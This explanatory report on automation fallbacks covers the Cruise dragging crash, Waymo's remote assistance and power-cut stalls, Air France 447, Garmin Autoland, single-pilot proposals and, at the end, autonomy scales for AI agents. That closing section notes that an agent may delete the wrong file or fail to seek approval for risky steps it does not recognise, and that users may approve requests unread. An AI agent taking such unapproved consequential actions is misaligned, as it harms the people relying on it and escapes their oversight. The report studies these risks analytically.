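| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered severe injuries.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise had given the car several ways to stop, and after a collision the software chose one based on the estimated severity. The software estimated severity from factors including the kind of object and where it had hit the car. The right response to a frontal collision with a pedestrian was an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, the car performed an "outermost lane stop", driving to the edge of the road, away from moving traffic.

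The unreliable classification of the pedestrian did not affect this choice. Exponent found that the software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so an unknown object got the same response as a person. The software's mistake was to place her beside the car instead of in front of it. It located impacts using its tracking data from just before the collision, when she was so close to the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, remained in view.

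The second error was in the car's map. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the place where it had stopped. If the software had located the impact correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as Cruise had designed it, but it acted on incorrect information about the situation. The car had reached a stable, stopped state 1.78 seconds after the impact, but it started moving again a twentieth of a second later to find a better place to stop.

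Whether a stop is safe depends on what is around and under the car. After a scrape in fast traffic, a car should pull over, because staying in its lane risks a second collision. But if a person is under the car, as in this case, pulling over could kill them. The software therefore has to work out what has happened before it can choose a safe state, using sensors that the collision may have blocked.

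The car had evidence that something was wrong. A camera on its left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made the left front wheel spin. A check on the car's own motion detected the difference in wheel speeds and finally stopped the car, although it could not identify the cause. Without that check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

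Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. Koopman similarly proposes that, after a collision, a driverless car should not move until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, and that it should wait briefly for remote staff to look. He suspects that Cruise had a reason to avoid such a wait, because the public and the press had criticised it for stalled cars that blocked traffic.

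### Whether the car could have missed her

Exponent and Koopman differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, citing a passage in Exponent's analysis, writes that the car would have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

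This was physically possible, but with little margin. The car was going 18.4 mph and had 21.5 feet in which to stop. Stopping in that distance requires decelerating at about 5.2 m/s² if the brakes act instantly, or about 6.9 m/s² if they take 0.2 seconds to respond. A car can brake that hard on a dry road. A person could hardly have reacted in time. Fast reactions are supposed to be an advantage of automated driving, but the software took about half a second to command any braking.

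Koopman also criticises the car's earlier behaviour. It more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software was also tracking a person who had stopped in front of a moving car, which would have led many drivers to slow down. Exponent agrees that the failure to anticipate her return to the lane contributed to the crash.

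The Nissan's driver bears most of the blame for the impact, though people can reasonably argue about it. The manoeuvre that followed is much less open to argument, because an attentive person would not have made it.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise met federal, state and city officials the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees had been told about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, but the company did not mention it in its first meetings with regulators. It played a video of the crash and left officials to interpret it themselves, though in three of these meetings a poor internet connection probably kept them from seeing it clearly. Journalists received a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

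California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October 2023, the department suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, ordered the company to explain why it should not face sanctions.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had open investigations at the time.

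Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said Cruise had brought the suspension on itself. It did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone. But the firm had interviewed no regulators, and Smith (2024) pointed out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason the service had to close.

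### Remote assistance and remote driving

Cruise contractors in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. In notes from an internal review, one of them recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel could not interview the contractors to verify this. Koopman found no indication that they called the emergency services; a bystander did so about two minutes after the crash. Rescuers later used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still.

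The contractors provided remote assistance, in which a person gives a vehicle information or advice while it drives itself. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers and brakes from a distance. On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. In its reply, Aurora (2026), which develops self-driving lorries, compares its staff to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. A lorry acts on a suggestion from Aurora's staff only if its software finds a safe way to do so.

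The following examples come from the companies' replies and Waymo's accounts of the power cut.

| Situation | What the vehicle asks for | What the person can answer | What the vehicle does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the road (Waymo) | Help in getting past | A suggested path, which the software can refuse | Keeps control and continues to look for its own solution |
| Dark traffic light (Waymo, 2025) | Confirmation that it may proceed | Confirmation, or none | May wait at the junction |
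| Suspected collision (Waymo) | Confirmation that it happened | Whether it happened | Pulls over with or without an answer |
| Unusual road closure (Aurora) | Human judgement about how to respond | Information or advice | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody replies |

In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant proposed a path and the car waited to take it because a cyclist was about to ride through, so the software remains responsible for avoiding collisions. According to Waymo's reply, assistants take seconds to answer on average, and in most cases the car resolves the question before the answer arrives.

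Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection than remote assistance does. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Someone driving a car from abroad would see the road a quarter of a second late, and their braking would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 25 mph, the car would travel about 18 feet in that half second, plus the distance it covered while the person reacted. A remote assistant's advice can also be out of date when it arrives, but the car can compare it with the current scene and reject it.

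Some companies let remote staff do a little more than advise the car. Tesla's can control a robotaxi directly, but they can take over only when it is stationary, and the system limits the car's speed and acceleration. A Waymo tool lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car onto the hard shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. Waymo says that it does not use remote drivers and that, as of February 2026, nobody had used this tool outside training. Even so, an employee using it would decide that the car should move, which is more than giving the car information.

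Waymo's assistants wait in a pool, answer a request from one car and return to the pool. Because they do not watch one car for hours, as the safety operator in Uber's test car did, they avoid the loss of vigilance that Mackworth found. But each assistant arrives in the middle of an unfamiliar situation and must judge it in seconds, a problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. If nearly every request calls for the same answer, they may also start to approve requests without looking closely.

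Waymo's assistants cannot correct a failure the car does not detect, because the car has to request help first. The Cruise software was wrong about where the impact was, and it pulled over on that basis without waiting for help. Waymo's cars also pull over after a collision without waiting for human confirmation. Cruise's experience suggests that this is safe only if the car can reliably detect a person underneath.

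### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of the company's assistants were in the Philippines, as Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. In its reply to Markey two weeks later, Waymo said it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, about half of them in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan.

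All the assistants must have a driving licence, pass drug tests and be certified separately for each type of request. Assistants abroad do not handle the most complex cases. An American group, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, talks to the police and passengers, and arranges towing.

Waymo (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The number on the road per assistant is lower, because some vehicles are always parked or charging. The fleet gave 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. These averages are possible only because most rides need little or no help.

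Waymo declined to tell Markey how often its cars request help or its ratio of assistants to vehicles, saying competitors could learn from the figures. It said that requests per mile had fallen as the software improved. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and spent several days at one of its centres. According to Waymo, the audit confirmed that the company follows the industry's recommended practice and that the work is assistance, not remote driving.

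In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report that accused the industry of a "stunning lack of transparency" and described large differences in safety practices between companies. The office argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter standards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. That seems right, since a backup driver can act when the connection fails or the remote assistant answers late. Companies may have good commercial reasons not to disclose how often their cars request help, but without those figures outsiders cannot judge whether there are enough assistants for a day with unusually many requests.

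### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E cut electricity to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark and, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), mobile phone networks also failed. Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

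Waymo's cars can handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But a car could also ask an assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when the service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, far more cars encountered dark signals. The cars crossed more than 7,000 of these signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested.

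City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That averages almost two for each car that drove in the area. The stoppages and the 7,000 crossings probably overlap, because a car could wait several minutes and then cross.

At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car that was keeping a fire engine from reaching a fire, according to Mass Transit (2026). He kept sending locations for the next three hours. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, found that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The true number may be higher, since SFMTA, the city's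 transport agency, cautioned that its records are incomplete.

The surge that delayed answers to the cars also slowed the telephone line that the emergency services had for reporting such problems, so a firefighter who needed a car moved might have had to wait too.

Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began a fleet-wide software update that gives each car information about regional power cuts, so that it can cross dark junctions with less delay. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for firefighters and police.

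In January, a Waymo representative refused to tell a public meeting how many cars had stalled, because the number was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption, but its representative could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges and would not commit to connecting the cars to the city's "avoid the area" notices, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Those notices would keep cars away from a fire without anyone having to answer a request.

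Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This is largely fair, because the cars could handle dark signals and the bottleneck was the staff. But Waymo had designed the software to send the requests, and much of the fix was a software change. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, saw a need to regulate how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

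### A queue with invented numbers

Remote assistance can quickly fall behind, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company has 1,000 driverless cars on the road and 25 assistants on duty. Each request takes one minute to answer, so one assistant can answer 60 an hour, and all 25 can answer 1,500.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Requests the staff can answer per hour | Growth of the backlog per hour |
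|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,500 | None |
| 1.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | None on average, but no spare capacity |
| 6 | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour and the assistants are busy two-thirds of the time. In a power cut, each car sends six requests an hour, one at each junction where the traffic lights are out. The assistants can answer 25 requests a minute, so after ten minutes 750 are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait half an hour.

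If every car stopped until it got an answer, the backlog would level off at about 750 waiting cars instead of continuing to grow by 4,500 an hour, because a stationary car does not reach another junction. The other 250 cars would send 1,500 requests an hour, exactly as many as the staff can answer. Each car would alternate between driving for ten minutes and waiting for thirty. At any time, three-quarters of the fleet would be standing in the road, although every car could drive and every assistant was working at full capacity.

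The company could restore the balance by having 100 assistants instead of 25, by cutting requests to 1.5 per car per hour, or by taking 750 cars off the road. Waymo tried all three in some form, with extra staff for surges, software that needs less confirmation, and a suspension of the service. Changing the software is the most reliable because it works from the first minute, while extra staff have to be available at short notice and a car has to find somewhere to park before it stops being an obstacle.

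On most days 25 assistants is a sensible number, because cars normally ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a street closed for a parade. If 1,000 requests an hour arrive independently of each other, there are about 17 in an average minute. More than 25 arrive in only about one minute in fifty, and the assistants soon catch up. In a larger fleet these fluctuations are smaller relative to the average, so the company can safely employ fewer assistants per car.

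A power cut undermines this reasoning because it gives all the cars the same reason to request confirmation at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The fluctuations no longer cancel out, and a larger fleet produces a larger surge of requests. The cars also run the same software, so if one needs confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out, others probably will too. A thousand ordinary taxis would have a thousand drivers, each deciding for themselves when to go.

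The event that causes the surge can also weaken the response, for example by knocking out the mobile network that connects cars to the people who advise them. If one of Waymo's four centres fails, the others can take over its work, but this does not help much if all four are already busy. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. That is a good precaution if the company acts before the cars are stuck in traffic.

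Other drivers can get around one stopped taxi, but several hundred can close the streets that ambulances and fire engines need, even if each car has reached a minimal risk condition. The consequences could be much worse after an earthquake or during a large fire than they were in December. Waymo and city officials agree that they rely too much on firefighters and police, who would have more urgent work in a disaster, to move disabled cars.

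### Crash rates

This does not mean that Waymo's cars crash more than human drivers do. In its February 2026 reply to Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. It called this a "tenfold increase in safety", which is accurate only for crashes that severe.

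Waymo's comparison with human drivers is better than Tesla's for Autopilot, because it uses human drivers in the same places and nobody takes over from Waymo's software when the driving becomes difficult. But Waymo made the calculation itself, and an outside assessor would have to check whether the human drivers were on similar streets at similar times of day, and how many of their crashes went unreported. Waymo's own crashes are easier to check, because the company does not ask NHTSA to redact its collision descriptions. TÜV SÜD's audit of remote assistance is independent evidence about staff and procedures, but it does not validate the crash rate.

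The 127 million miles Waymo had covered were too few for a reliable comparison of deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Americans drive a little over three trillion miles, or roughly 80 million miles per death. At that rate, one would expect one or two deaths in Waymo's mileage. Serious injuries are more common, so the 90% figure has a firmer basis. By February, Waymo was adding more than four million miles a week, so comparisons of deaths will become more informative over time.

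Cruise's record shows that a good average is not enough to judge a fallback. The crash in October 2023 was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, according to Quinn Emanuel. Those miles gave little or no evidence of what the car would do with a person underneath it, because that had not happened before. A company can test such cases in simulation or on a track, but only if somebody thinks of them. After the crash, Cruise employees described this one as an "insane hypothetical".

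Crash rates also leave out most of the harm from the power cut, because they don't count a car that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything. If Waymo's 90% figure is roughly right, the injuries its cars avoid over a year probably outweigh one evening of blocked streets, but a city preparing for an earthquake needs to know about both. The data on stoppages of two minutes or more would be a useful start, especially if companies published them routinely and recorded how long each car took to move.

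## Air France 447 and automatic emergency landing

Unlike a car, an aircraft cannot stop while its crew work out what is wrong. Airlines rely on professional pilots as the fallback. These pilots train for emergencies in simulators and are supposed to watch the instruments while the automation flies. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

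Some small aircraft now have the opposite arrangement, in which a computer takes over if the pilot can't fly.

### From cruise to the sea

The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from recorders recovered from the seabed 23 months after the crash. The BEA is France's air accident investigation authority and, like the NTSB, does not assign legal blame.

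The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 flight hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left-hand seat, who was monitoring, was 37 and had 6,547 hours.

An airliner calculates its speed from air pressure, which it measures partly with forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. The probes are heated, but at high altitude ice crystals can build up inside faster than the heaters can clear them. The blockage usually lasts a minute or two. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes on flight 447, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Without consistent speeds, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected.

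The aircraft lost its stall protection at the same time. Pilots fly an A330 with a small stick beside the seat, and computers move the control surfaces in response. The computers normally also limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, because beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. With this limit, the aircraft cannot stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the computers switched to a backup mode called alternate law, which has no such limit and only sounds a warning as a stall approaches.

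| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and starts to pull the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 0:11 | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again; the aircraft is at about 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying selects maximum thrust and pulls the nose up |
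| 1:32 | The monitoring pilot takes control; the pilot flying takes it back almost immediately without saying so |
| 1:37 | The captain returns; within seconds the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down; the stall warning starts again |
| 3:27 | The aircraft is approaching 10,000 feet |
| 4:12 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

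The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet, near its maximum altitude, when the autopilot disconnected. It rolled to the right, and the pilot flying corrected this with large side-to-side movements of the stick. He also pulled back, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed. It peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell, stalled, with its nose still up.

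All three speed displays were correct again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft had slowed to 185 knots and the stall warning was sounding, so the crew had a new problem, much worse than the one that had caused the handover.

### A warning that stopped at the wrong time

The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. These sensors need enough airflow to work properly, so the computers reject their readings if all the measured speeds are below 60 knots. This rule prevents false alarms, but flight 447 stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the angle of attack was above 40 degrees.

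When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he then wrongly pulled back, and the warning stopped. The BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover the aircraft by this stage, so the flaw in the warning did not cause the stall. But it made it much harder for the captain to understand what was happening when he returned.

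The first minute was confusing too. The flight control computers had detected the sudden drop in measured speeds, but the cockpit's fault display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot how to move the nose and wings, disappeared and reappeared several times. At one point the bars indicated a slight nose-up movement while the stall warning was sounding.

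Neither copilot mentioned a stall. The one flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said, "I have the impression we have speed." His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but in an A330 neither pilot can easily see how the other is moving the stick.

### A handover without notice

The A330's autopilot disconnected as soon as the problem appeared, at night and in cloud, and the pilots had to work out why. The pilot flying took control almost immediately, which would have counted as an excellent takeover time in a car experiment. But he had no notice, whereas a Level 3 car normally keeps driving for a while after a takeover request.

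The copilots now had to fly by hand at high altitude, where the controls need a gentler touch and the margin before a stall is small. BEA found that neither had trained for this. Both had practised with unreliable speed readings in a simulator a few months earlier, but at low altitude and without the long list of fault messages they saw over the Atlantic.

The crew's best response would have been to keep pitch and thrust roughly where they were and wait for the airspeed readings to return. In alternate law, the aircraft holds nearly level flight if the pilot doesn't push or pull the stick, and it needs only small corrections in roll.

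The BEA studied earlier flights on which A330s and similar aircraft lost their speed readings in cruise, and found that none of the crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre for this failure. Almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. But none of these aircraft strayed far from its flight path. The crew of Air France 447 was therefore typical in failing to identify the problem, but unusual in holding the nose up for so long. The BEA considers the first sharp pull fairly understandable as a startled pilot's reaction, but found no single explanation for why he kept pulling.

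Its broader criticism is that the procedures assume a crew will first stabilise the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. A bad enough surprise can leave the crew unable to do either, and then the procedure for the fault doesn't help because nobody looks it up. Bainbridge had made a similar point about industrial operators, who get control back only when something has gone wrong.

### Which skills fade

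A pilot flying without automation needs hand-eye skills to read the instruments and move the controls, and cognitive skills to keep track of the aircraft's position, remember what comes next and recognise when an instrument is wrong. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots retained their hand-eye skills well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated.

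Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how this affects their skills. They put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. Each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (a climb away from the runway instead of a landing) with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out instructions but offered no advice.

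The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automation off. During the arrival, pilots flying with neither autopilot nor flight director missed 15% of their assigned speeds and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% with full automation. These differences were not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Only one pilot completed this part without a significant error. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. They lost track of where they were and what they had to do next, although they still remembered how to operate the older navigation equipment.

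One test resembled the Air France emergency. The researchers blocked the pressure system, so every speed display was wrong, and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified the fault. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Fourteen correctly responded to the first warning by lowering the nose. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13.

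Casner and colleagues also interrupted the pilots about every two minutes to ask whether they were thinking about the flight. When the flight management computer was navigating, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings.

This suggests that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they don't. But this is a correlation among 16 people, and a pilot who is weaker to begin with might both daydream more and make more errors. The study also had no comparison group of pilots from less automated aircraft, so it can't show how much of the weakness is due to automation.

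Casner and colleagues found that hand-eye skills last, but they limit this finding to skills that pilots once learned well. The Air France copilots had not been taught to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so their crude handling of flight 447 does not contradict the finding.

### Changes in training

The BEA recommended that European regulators require pilots to regularly practice recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. It also asked European and American regulators to consider a cockpit display of the angle of attack, which the A330's pilots could not see directly.

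Airlines now train for this kind of emergency much more than they did in 2009. Since 2016, European rules have required training in preventing and recovering from upsets, such as stalls. Since 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to handle full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, although that rule was more a response to another 2009 stall crash, near Buffalo, New York.

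Practice should help most with handling, because a pilot who has felt how an aircraft responds at 35,000 feet is less likely to pull too hard. Coping with surprise is harder to teach, because pilots in a simulator expect something to fail and often know roughly what it will be. In Casner's study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Varied and unannounced faults would be a better test, though pilots would still know that no lives were at risk.

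### When the computer takes over from the pilot

Many small aircraft fly with only one pilot. If that pilot faints, the passengers have nobody to replace them. Emergency Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, is a fallback for this situation. It works in five steps:

1. **Activation.** A passenger or the pilot can press a button. The system can also activate itself if there are signs that the pilot may be incapacitated, such as a loss of cabin pressure or a lack of response to its prompts.
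2. **Choice of airport.** The software compares the runways within range, taking into account their length, the weather and wind, the terrain on the way and the remaining fuel.
3. **Announcements.** An automated voice reports the emergency to air traffic control by radio, while the cockpit screens tell the passengers what is happening.
4. **Flight and approach.** The system controls the direction, height and engine power, and follows a satellite-guided approach to the runway.
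5. **Landing.** It touches down, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

A pilot who is able to fly can cancel Autoland and take back control.

The system infers incapacity from the state of the aircraft and from what the pilot does or fails to do, without examining the pilot. It can therefore judge a capable pilot to be incapacitated or miss a real incapacitation. It made such an error in its first reported use in an emergency.

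On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, using Garmin's Autoland system. Garmin confirmed the landing (Thurber, 2025, *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation*). The aircraft was built in 1984, and a workshop had fitted Autoland only in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. It had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (ABC News, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*).

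The pilots had not passed out, although early reports left this open. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the cabin suddenly lost pressure after take-off. The pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* adds that the pressure loss occurred at 23,000 feet, that Autoland activated itself, and that the pilots monitored it because flying conditions were complex. The automated radio messages still reported "pilot incapacitation", according to the news aggregator Particle.news.

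Autoland correctly treated the loss of pressure as dangerous, because a person without oxygen at that height can think clearly for only a few minutes, but it wrongly treated the pilots as incapacitated. The error did no harm, as they could have switched the system off and chose not to. The flight is good evidence that Autoland can choose an airport and land in a real emergency, but weaker evidence that a passenger would be safe alone with an unconscious pilot, since two qualified pilots were watching throughout and could have intervened.

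A machine is a good fallback in some ways because it is never startled or out of practice, and it has one well-defined task, to get the aircraft onto a runway. But it needs working sensors. When a pilot collapses, the aircraft and its sensors are usually in good order. On flight 447, the automation disconnected because its measurements had failed, and an emergency landing system that relied on the same blocked probes might have worked no better. Human and automatic fallbacks therefore suit different failures.

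### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

In an airliner, the two pilots are each other's fallback. Manufacturers have proposed letting one of them sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. A later step would be to have only one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots for all jet airliners.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study concluded in June 2025 that, with today's cockpits, flying with one pilot during cruise "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two. The main concerns were fatigue, grogginess after waking, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, physical needs such as going to the toilet, and how to detect an incapacitated pilot.

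Workload rises at the handovers. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, note that the pilots would need a briefing each time one of them left or returned. If something went wrong while one was away, the pilot at the controls would have to deal with it and brief a colleague who had just woken up. In simulator tests, crews reported difficulty working as a team again after such an interruption.

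The sleeping pilot may also be unfit to help at first. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The project's simulator experiment found no effect on crew performance, but it had few participants. European guidance for cockpit naps already recommends a 20-minute recovery period before a pilot takes control, which would have been too long to help on flight 447. Pilots would sleep for longer under the new proposal, and most of those in the simulator found it hard to stick to a recovery period in an emergency, when a captain in particular would want to be involved at once.

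Pilot incapacity is a more basic problem. With two pilots in the cockpit, one can notice that the other has stopped responding and take over. If the second pilot is asleep, a machine has to detect the collapse reliably without repeatedly waking the second pilot for false alarms.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, called it "a clear validation" of their concerns but "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots in Europe, also thinks the idea has stalled for now. *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research and attributed the pause to union opposition, although EASA gives only safety reasons.

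Neither side is neutral, since unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft. The study's findings support the unions' case against flying today's airliners with one pilot. They are less informative about the cockpits manufacturers have in mind, because the manufacturers did not provide details of the systems that would support the crew at handovers, as Rutten and colleagues note. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge how much the systems would help.

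EASA now plans to focus on testing new cockpit technology, including monitors for alertness and incapacity, on flights with two pilots. Testing with two pilots first is sensible because the second pilot can catch a monitor's mistakes while airlines learn how often it makes them.

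## AI agents that act on computers

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as running code, filling in web forms, sending messages or giving work to other agents. The software passes the task to the model, which chooses an action. The software performs the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. This continues until the agent finishes or asks for help, or until someone stops it.

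Suppose someone asks an agent to clear old files out of a shared folder. The agent carries out the task, but the request does not specify who will notice if it deletes the wrong file or who will restore the file.

### Scales of autonomy for agents

People who write about agents often use driving as a model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, cites the SAE levels as an example of a scale that regulators and industry can build on. It describes the "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues as analogous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people.

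Morris and colleagues name their autonomy levels after the AI's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, describes the Level 2 AI as a consultant that does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and the Level 3 AI as a collaborator that coordinates goals and tasks with the person as an equal. These descriptions divide up the work, much as Sheridan and Verplank did, but do not specify who notices or corrects mistakes.

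*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names its five levels after the user's role. It does not cite the SAE levels, but its scale is closer to them in that each level specifies the controls the user must have. The table sorts the paper's descriptions of the levels into the three jobs.

| Level and user's role | Execution | Monitoring | Response when something goes wrong |
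|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | User, with help from the agent on request | User | User |
| 2, collaborator | Both | User, who can see all the agent's work | User can take over at any time |
| 3, consultant | Mostly the agent | User reviews the work; agent asks for advice | User can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4, approver | Agent | Agent must recognise failures and risky steps | Agent asks the user to approve a step or solve a problem |
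| 5, observer | Agent | User, through activity logs | Agent keeps trying; user can only switch it off |

The "user" can also be another AI agent, so the table does not guarantee that a person is involved at any level.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. In their example, the same agent handles the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, at different levels of autonomy. At Level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does some of the analysis. At Level 4, the agent plans and writes the report, and interrupts the user only for things like a password or approval of the format. At Level 5, it delivers a finished report.

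The approver at Level 4 has much the same job as the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car. The arrangement also has the same weakness, because the agent does not ask for approval if it fails to recognise that a step is risky. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find it hard to tell which actions are consequential. They also worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them.

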